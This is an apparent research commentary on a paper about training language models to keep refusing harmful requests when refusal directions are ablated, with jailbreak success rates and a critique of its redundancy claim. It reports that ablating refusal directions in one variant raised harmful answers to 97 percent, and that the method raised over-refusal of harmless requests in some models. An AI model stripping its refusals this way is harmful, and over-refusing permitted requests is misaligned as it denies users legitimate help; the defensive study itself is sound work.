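*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) takes its name from safety engineering, where a system that fails closed denies access when a part breaks. In each round of training, Coalson and Hong find a direction that controls refusal, remove it and all directions found earlier from the activations, and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. They also keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

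After ten rounds on five models, the average success rate of six jailbreak methods had fallen from about 28 percent to 1.6 percent. The best of four competing defenses reached 2.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful also fell, from 72 to 46 percent in Llama-2-7B and from 100 to 76 percent in Gemma-2-9B, but by at most ten points in the other three models.

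Coalson and Hong then removed all ten directions from Llama-3-8B at once, which raised harmful answers only from 0 to 1 percent. In a variant trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, the same test raised them to 97 percent. Coalson and Hong conclude that the ten directions mediate refusal redundantly.

Instead, the model must be relying on something the search didn't find, because it still refuses with all ten directions removed. The last round of training also removed all ten, so the test mainly confirms that the training worked. Directions six to ten were close to zero on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't capture.

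Adding the directions one at a time gives better evidence that several of them can cause refusals. Three of the ten each made the model refuse more than 90 percent of harmless requests. But a single harm detector could feed all of them, just as it could feed several late heads.

The jailbreak results fit a shared source at least as well as independent ones. Compared with plain harmful requests, two of the attacks weakened the first two directions by 53 to 58 percent and the next three by 25 to 45 percent. Coalson and Hong stress that no attack shut off all five, but a weaker signal from a common detector would also cause all five to drop at once. Removing the harmfulness direction from early layers would help decide between these explanations. All five directions should weaken together if they share a source, while at least some should stay active if their sources are independent.
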